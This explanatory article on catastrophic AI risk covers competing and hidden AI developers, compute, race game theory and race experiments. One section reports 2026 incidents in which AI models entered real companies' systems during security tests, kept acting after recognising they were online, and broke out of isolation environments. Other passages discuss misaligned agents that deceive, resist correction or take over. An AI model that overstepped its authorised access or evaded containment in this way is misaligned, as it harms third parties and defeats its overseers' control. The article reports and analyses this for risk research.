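# Several competing AI systems, or one built in secret, as a source of catastrophic risk

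## Why the number and visibility of AI developers matter

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that an AI system, or people using one, will cause harm on a scale ranging from a world war to human extinction. Researchers have usually studied it by imagining one leading system controlled by one known developer. But in late 2026, several companies sell systems of roughly equal ability, developers in the United States and China compete for the lead, and the leading companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. The risk therefore depends partly on how many developers could build a dangerous system, and partly on how much of their work rivals, governments and the public can see.

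### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in the spring of 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models. To train such a model, a developer runs a program that adjusts the model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the model predicts text, code and images well. Further rounds of training reward it for solving problems and following instructions. Training requires data, skilled staff, algorithms (the design of the model and the methods of training it) and a great deal of compute. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, or the stock of chips that supplies it. For example, a warehouse of Nvidia chips can spend three months on one training run and then run models that answer customers' questions.

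Compute is the easiest of these ingredients to count. An advance in algorithms may fit on a page of notes, and engineers take it with them when they change employers. Anyone with access to a dataset can copy it. Staff numbers are a poor measure because a few people may account for most of the progress. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and each one can only be in one place. They come from a small number of factories and use a lot of electricity. Because some chips are faster than others, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which equals the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, has 20,000 H100e.

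Measuring computing power in H100e makes it possible to estimate how long a given number of chips would take to train a model. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 training operations a second. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, but marks the figure as speculative. If the chips run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 20,000 H100e would finish that run in about 95 days. For Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, the estimate is 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which would take the same chips between eight and nine days.

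The computation used in training, or compute, is much easier to estimate for some models than for others. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training data, an outsider can calculate it, because training takes roughly six operations per weight in use for each token, or fragment of text, that the model trains on. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion weights at a time and trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 22 billion by 36 trillion gives about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these numbers for their flagship models, and Epoch AI's table lists the compute for many of them as "Unknown". Compute also does not determine how capable a model is. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a (speculative) compute estimate more than seven times that of GPT-5, yet it scored slightly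 lower on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

### The field in December 2026

US companies lead AI development, and the gaps between them are small. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations, in coding, science, office work and general knowledge, into an Intelligence Index. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model had 50. Three weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Google had a model at 60 and OpenAI had gained five points with GPT-6.2 Astra, so both companies had passed October's top score. Anthropic still led with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

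The ranking of models also depends on the test. In October, six models from five companies each came first on at least one of the nine evaluations. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2 on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and cybersecurity.

Epoch AI calculates that the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. At that rate, the two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress. Even that may be too precise, because the margins of error are wider than the gaps between models. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026 that scored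 158, runs from 155 to 166. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken the top two places, though Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from the organization's daily work.

Chinese developers are some months behind American ones. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough chips can run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's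 Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Three months is probably the low end. Models score higher on public benchmarks when they have seen similar questions in training, and the gap widens when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the delay at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60 percent of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. On one test of expert reasoning and knowledge, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 60, although the two are equal on the scale Raschka used. Percentages can make the gap look smaller than it is, because a small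 difference in score may take months of work to close. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

A model that is months behind the most advanced ones can also do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Another finding it lists from that month is that the same model family could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Nobody can count the people who hold a copy of an open-weight model, so nobody knows how many actors already have these capabilities.

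All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. Developers may also have internal models, which they have not released but may be using in-house. Acharya and Delaney give an example in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 but held back for months another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Raschka likewise cautions that companies may have reached the scores above earlier in private. If one company releases its models a month after finishing them and another waits six months, the public ranking could put the two in the wrong order. A later section covers the evidence on how long these delays are.

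### One leading system, and two departures from that picture

When a single, known developer builds a powerful AI system, the system could cause a catastrophe in two ways. First, it could be misaligned, which means that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. For example, a company might train an AI agent to raise sales and get one that lies to customers, because lying raised sales during training. That agent would be a nuisance, but a system with similar faults could be catastrophic if it could also copy itself, resist correction and outplan the people in charge of it. Second, the system could do what its users want when they want something terrible, such as a new pathogen or permanent rule over everyone else. In both cases, governments and researchers know which developer to watch, and the danger passes if that developer takes enough care.

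A central question in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was whether there would be a single leader in AI, and the usual vocabulary comes from that book. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A company would have this advantage if its AI could disable every other country's weapons and computers before anyone reacted. A big lead is not always decisive. For example, only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain control of the Soviet Union.

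A leader that does use such an advantage creates a unipolar outcome, in which one AI system or its owner holds power that nobody can match. Bostrom calls the resulting world order a "singleton". An example would be a world government that enforces its decisions with the only advanced AI. In a multipolar outcome, several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. This would be the case if the United States, China and three companies each had an advanced AI and none could overrule the rest. Many arrangements lie in between. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues for taking the decentralised end more seriously, mentions a world with a few separate national projects. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Raemon and Dakara use a looser definition and call any future multipolar if "no single AI or agent takes over the world". That would include a future in which one developer is well ahead but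 leaves the others alone.

Bostrom argued that the likely outcome depends on how quickly machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts, even with a short lead. If it takes decades, followers have time to catch up. The gaps between developers in 2026 are consistent with either outcome. A two-month lead is small while everyone advances at the present pace. But if AI systems took over research at the leading company and made it ten times faster, the company would make twenty months of progress at today's rate in two months, and competitors without the same help would fall far behind. A field that has several comparable developers now may therefore not have them later.

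While several developers are building advanced AI, one careful developer is not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Each additional developer is another place where a system could turn out misaligned or fall into the wrong hands, and competition may push all of them to test less (the next section covers formal models of this). Systems with different owners will also interact, sometimes in ways that no owner planned. But rivals may also keep each other in check. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* weighs the instability of a world in which any of several actors might attempt a takeover against the dangers of having only one project, where a single accident or theft is enough to cause a catastrophe and fewer independent testers look for deception by the AI. It also points out that the prospect of one project winning outright could provoke its rivals to attack first.

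In the other case, there is still a single leader, but its identity is unknown. If the most capable system belongs to a project that others cannot see, regulators inspect the wrong models and safety researchers study weaker ones. A rival company that wrongly believes it is ahead may take time for careful testing while another developer extends its lead, and one that wrongly suspects a hidden leader may cut its testing short for no reason.

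### Three kinds of hidden project

A hidden project is an AI development effort that conceals its existence or true capability from rivals and monitors. These projects can have little else in common, so a method that exposes one may be useless against another.

A company can hide how capable its internal model is, even though everybody knows the company exists and analysts may have a fair idea of how many chips it owns. For example, a developer might sell a competent programming assistant while an unreleased successor runs most of its research department, and assure the government that the two are about equally capable. A company can also hold a model back without hiding what it can do. OpenAI announced its mathematics result publicly, so outsiders knew that the model existed and had some idea of its abilities. A company might conceal a model's abilities to protect trade secrets, delay regulation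 or avoid attracting thieves. Satellite photographs of its data centres would show nothing unusual, but an employee or auditor with access to the model could quickly reveal the secret.

A government may hide the existence of its AI programme. Governments have secrecy laws, military land and budgets that few people see. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed more than 100,000 people during the Second World War, most of whom did not know that they were helping to build an atomic bomb. A secret AI programme would need chips, electricity and experienced staff, and the government would have to obtain them all without anyone noticing or take over a company that already had them.

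A government, a company or a faction within either may secretly break an agreement. Suppose that the major powers agree to limit the size of training runs and to report their chips and data centres to a monitoring body. The computing power they report is called declared compute, and any they leave out is undeclared compute. If a country lists ten data centres and runs an eleventh beneath a steelworks, the eleventh's compute is undeclared. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to the agreed rules, for instance by sending inspectors to compare the serial numbers of chips in a data centre with the manufacturer's sales records. Other fields have needed it too, as when the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years.

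A developer that breaks an agreement to stop can also take the lead with far fewer resources than it would need in an open race. With a twentieth of the leading company's chips, it would have little hope of catching up in the 2026 market, but if everyone else had stopped, it would only have to pass the point where they stopped.

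## How each added developer changes the chance of disaster

Suppose that each of several developers has the same probability, p, of causing a catastrophe, and that one developer's failure has no bearing on another's. A single developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, so n developers all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them fails is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

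If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is just under 10 percent with two developers, about 23 percent with five and about 40 percent with ten. To bring the total for five developers back to 5 percent, each would have to cut its own risk to about 1 percent.

Nobody knows how likely a given developer is to cause a disaster, and the risk surely differs between developers. If the risks are independent, four careful developers with a risk of 1 percent each and a careless one with a risk of 20 percent have a combined risk of about 23 percent. Without the careless one, the total is under 4 percent. So a new developer with good safety practices adds little risk, but a single reckless one can account for most of the total.

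The formula stops working if the failures have a common cause. Suppose five developers train their models by the same method, and the method has a flaw nobody has noticed. Either all five models are dangerous or none is, and the total risk stays at 5 percent however many developers there are. Real developers' failures probably have a mix of shared and separate causes. If about half of each developer's risk came from a shared flaw and the rest from its own mistakes, the total risk for five would be about 14 percent.

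When developers' failures are correlated, it is less likely that at least one developer fails but much more likely that they all do. If each of five developers had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, all five would fail about three times in ten million. If a shared flaw caused them to fail together, the chance would be 5 percent, and nobody would then have a sound system to help contain the others.

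### Shared causes in the 2026 test break-ins

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. These incidents, though not catastrophic, give some idea of whether different models fail for the same reasons. OpenAI reported first, on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases involving its Claude models, and the company found a fourth in August. Meta disclosed a case in early August, which CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted as the third such case in recent weeks. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed its models had also entered real companies' systems.

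Some of the incidents had a common cause. Anthropic found that all four of its cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reported that Meta also blamed its evaluation partner, and TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) identified the firm running the test as Irregular. Meta said its case resembled those at other companies, in a statement published in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). If Irregular also built Anthropic's tests, then one supplier's mistakes exposed the models of two developers.

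Faulty tests give models the opportunity to do harm, but two cases suggest that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also share a tendency to pursue a task too far, whether or not the test is faulty. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them.

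The models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the episode. Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulation of that case that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Copies of a single model behaved more alike. Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in all four runs of its test.

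The failures were neither independent nor perfectly correlated. The evidence does not allow a more exact figure, because nobody has published a count of the developers that ran similar tests without incident. The disclosure dates also make the cases look more closely linked than they were, since once one company discloses a problem, others look for it in their own files. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, but the company only discovered it in August, while gathering records for an outside investigation.

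### When the most optimistic developer decides

A developer can also cause harm by deliberately taking a step it wrongly believes is safe. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help someone design a pathogen, and each considers publishing the weights. Four decide the danger is too great, but the fifth thinks the benefits to medicine are greater and publishes. The caution of the other four makes no difference, because nobody can recall the weights.

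Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can take a step alone and each relies on its own judgement. Some members will overestimate the value of the step and others will underestimate it. The group's average estimate may be quite accurate, but the member with the highest estimate decides what happens, and that estimate tends to be too high. This happens even in the paper's model, where every actor wants only the common good and errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic.

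Suppose that publishing the weights has a true value of −1, so it does more harm than good. Each company's estimate equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A company mistakenly sees a benefit if its error is greater than +1, which happens 15.9 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the formula from the start of this section gives a 29 percent chance that at least one of two companies publishes, rising to 49.9 percent with four companies and 58 percent with five. (Bostrom and colleagues say that the chance passes 50 percent at four, which is slightly too high.) If the true value were −2, a single company would mistakenly see a benefit only 2.3 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of five publishes would be 11 percent. The curse is therefore worst for steps that are moderately harmful, or whose harm is hard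 to see in advance.

In a real case from 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia, as many other people could have done. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same problem occurs in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because the party most pessimistic about the plan can block it. An agreement to stop an AI race could fail this way.

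Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The simplest of the several methods they describe is for the actors to share their evidence and discuss it. But the evidence may be dangerous to share, the actors may still disagree afterwards, and they may not know who the others are.

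An actor that cannot talk to the others can still correct its estimate of a step's value by assuming that everyone else has considered the step and declined, because its decision matters only in that case. In the paper's example, the true values of the possible steps and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. To use this method, an actor needs to know roughly how many others could act. A company that knows of three rivals but not of two hidden projects will set its threshold too low.

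The actors can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group. They might obey an existing law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. In a simulation with five actors, majority voting did almost as well as knowing the true value. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines. National law is a weaker remedy for AI because the same problem recurs among countries, and the country with the most favourable view of a technology will be the one to permit it.

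A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that the world owes a great deal to people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues had already considered this objection, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret US documents about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would probably have opposed it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount. Both replies are plausible, but neither settles how often acting alone has turned out well. The objection is strongest for steps that can be reversed. A good record on smaller matters offers little reassurance about a step that could kill millions of people.

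*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI and warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Better estimates of the danger would not stop these officials, because they would already understand it.

### Teams that cut safety to win

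The calculations so far treat each developer's level of care as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how that level changes when teams compete. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI counts, however many teams compete, so any extra risk from adding teams comes from how they behave.

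A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The easiest case to work out is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and suppose that the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up can respond in two ways:

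- It can stay behind. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To make up for its lower capability, it must cut its safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ.

Overtaking is better if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake. Any less safety would add risk for no benefit. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

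s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The leader can be more cautious if its lead is bigger or if it could tolerate a rival's victory.

More teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the gap at the top. Suppose that capabilities are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, n random points divide that range into n + 1 equal parts, so the average gap between the best team and the runner-up is 1/(n + 1). If e = 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, and the average risk is

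1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

The chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues let capability range from 0 to a maximum of µ. Their formula for this case, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), gives the same results when µ and e are both 1.

These percentages are high because, when µ = 1, giving up all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If µ is 10, capability matters far more than corner-cutting, and the risk falls to about 10 percent for two teams and 22 percent for five. None of these percentages is a forecast. A single team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so all of the danger in the model comes from competition. In reality, a lone developer can also make mistakes, which would add to the risk.

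In the same model, if no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The drawback is extra danger in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the drawback balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if µ is at least en. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks to make up for their weakness.

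The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Range of capability and enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

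Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble, and a leader that doesn't know a rival is close has no special reason to hurry. Which of the other two conditions is safer depends on enmity and the range of capability. With high enmity, it is at least as safe for teams to know only their own capability as to know everyone's. With lower enmity and a narrow range of capability, it is safer for them to know everyone's. Secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

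Extra teams add danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, if µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

### Whether a worse disaster would stop the race

It seems natural to expect that, if the possible disaster were bad enough, everyone would slow down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is wrong when the disaster would strike every competitor equally. Tan's model has two players, and either can deploy an advanced AI first. Deployment costs I. The AI works with probability π, in which case it is worth V, and the player who came late receives a share S of that value. If the AI fails, each player loses D, no matter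 who deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

- for the player who deploys first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player who follows, SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose that the AI has a 50 percent chance of working, deployment costs 1, a disaster costs each player 10, and the winner takes everything. Going first beats following once the AI is worth more than 2, but the player who deploys expects to gain only if it is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". If the AI is worth 8, the player who deploys expects to lose 2, and the player who follows expects to lose 5. Each would rather deploy than follow, although both expect to be worse off than if nobody deployed. If a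 disaster costs 100 instead of 10, the suicide region runs from 2 to 102. In the original example, a planner who cared about both players would count the damage to each and wait until the AI was worth 22.

The conclusion assumes that holding back achieves nothing. In the payoffs above, a player who waits faces the same chance of disaster as one who deploys, because the rival goes ahead with an equally dangerous system. If the rival would also wait, deploying should be compared with nobody deploying, and a player who expects to lose 2 should not deploy. The same applies if the delay gives researchers time to make the AI safer. Tan's model includes a learning curve, on which π rises with time spent on safety research, but Tan compares the two players' payoffs at a single moment, when π is the same for both. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers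 the period before a race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The main disagreement is therefore about whether one side's restraint can still influence the other.

Tan also considers players who believe they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a company thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of working and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. With the numbers above, deploying first reduces the company's expected loss from a disaster by 1, which equals the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing. Greater fear of a disaster makes the company more eager to deploy, and its rival may reason in the same way. Tan sees this thinking in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have presented their companies as safer or better alternatives to others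 and may be sincere, although only one company can be the safest.

The results of both models depend heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption. In Tan's example, if the follower received about 45 percent of the AI's value, players would wait as long as the planner would. At 50 percent, they would have no reason to go first. Low enmity has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Tan also proposes making a company deposit money that it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of a global disaster, which Tan admits is impossible, but a smaller deposit would still help.

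The AI market in late 2026 does not look like a winner-takes-all contest, but companies and governments that expect a short lead to become decisive soon may race as if it were one.

### Whether safety slows a developer down

Both models also assume that caution slows development. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, make the same assumption but allow for other consequences of carelessness. They vary how much faster unsafe developers advance in their game. An unsafe developer may lose everything in a disaster, and customers may also find out about its methods and reject its products.

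In a model of a short race with a large prize, where unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, private and public interests conflict if an unsafe developer's chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. In that range everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe developers do better, so their approach spreads. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without regulation. Below 33 percent, faster progress is worth the risk in the model. In a very long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and regulators may have to deal with developers that are more cautious than is good for society when the risk is low.

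Unsafe development was also much less common in simulations where a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few. When every developer had the same number of competitors, it made almost no difference who competed with whom. A simple count of developers therefore misses the influence of a few well-connected companies, which may set the standard for the rest. However, a disaster in this game harms only the developers that took risks. A misaligned AI could harm everyone, so the figure of 33 percent should not be read as an acceptable level of risk.

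Safety work can also improve a product. Anthropic's newer models did harm less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated break-in, and more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning that Anthropic had found in its models. This is some evidence against a strict trade-off, although the company did not report how much time the work took. It also said that safety research needs to advance faster than capabilities, and that it therefore supports coordinating the pace of development.

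### People and AI models in a race game

Two experiments in 2026 tested how players behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired human participants in a game. It lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split the prize if they were level. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

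When the risk is high, two players who both choose Unsafe can expect to earn less than two who both choose Safe. Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect 61 points with a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 with 60 percent and 7 with 90 percent.

The researchers had predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. A player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.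 Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this effect was weaker, and it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Since the researchers searched for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI models in August and compared their play with the human data. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Although the title refers to frontier models, most of the seven were small, cheap versions.

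Strategies differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when the risk was high, which is close to the best strategy given the payoffs. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, human games fell into all eleven, while every Opus 5 game fell into one of two. If rival companies relied on the same model for strategic advice, they might therefore make the same mistakes at the same time.

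The study gives good reasons not to treat these rates as stable traits of the models. In a separate part, the researchers added a description of the company's executive to the instructions. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also checked whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the game only 22 percent of the time, so a model can make moves that look strategic without keeping track of the race.

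In both experiments, a setback hurt only the player who won, so neither tested the shared disaster at the centre of Tan's argument. Pham and colleagues also ran races with more players, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16 percent of decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate of Unsafe choices rose steadily with the number of players. But they ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players, so the results cannot isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

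## What rivals know about each other, and how secrecy changes a race

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, teams take the fewest risks when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and bitter rivals can become more reckless once they know each other's capabilities. If AI companies behave the same way, secrecy makes a race safer and publishing test results makes it more dangerous. Later models often produce different results because they allow for luck or let companies respond to what they learn.

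### Adding luck to the race

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) starts from the same two-player game. A player's performance is its capability minus its safety level, s. As before, µ is the highest possible capability and e is the enmity between the players.

In the earlier model, the player with the higher performance always wins, even by a tiny margin. Emery and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since a weaker team may pick a better line of research or simply be lucky. In their version, a player whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability

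1 / (1 + exp(−md))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, the winner is random. A player with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time when m is 5 and 99 percent of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the game approaches the earlier model.

If neither player knows their own capability or the other's, both choose the same safety level, 1/(2eT), up to a maximum of 1. T measures how closely the players' capabilities cluster once luck is included. When capabilities cluster tightly, a small cut in safety is more likely to change the winner, so both players cut safety more.

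If each player knows only its own capability, x, and luck plays no part, the equilibrium safety level is x/(1 + e), where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, a player with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.53, and one with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.11. Luck complicates the formula, but more capable players still choose more safety.

If both capabilities are public, the players respond to the gap between them. The calculation is simplest when they are level. A player that raises its safety by a small amount, δ, makes its AI safer in the half of cases in which it wins, a gain of δ/2. It also lowers its chance of winning by mδ/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The gain and the loss balance when

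s = 2/(me)

With e = 0.9, equally capable players choose a safety level of 0.44 if m is 5, and complete safety if m is 2. Without luck, they would abandon safety altogether. A gap in capability also lowers the risk. If m is 5 and one player is ahead by 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.69 and the follower 0.36, and the chance of disaster is 41 percent, compared with 56 percent when they are level.

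Publishing capabilities therefore leads players to relax if they discover that they are far apart, and to cut corners if they discover that they are close. Luck weakens the second effect, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. When µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9, Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is greater than about 6. That figure can't be assumed to hold in other cases, because at those settings the formulas without luck give a risk of about 49 percent under both public and private knowledge, so a small change can make either one riskier. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as the alternatives at every level of decisiveness, but a real developer knows something about its own models.

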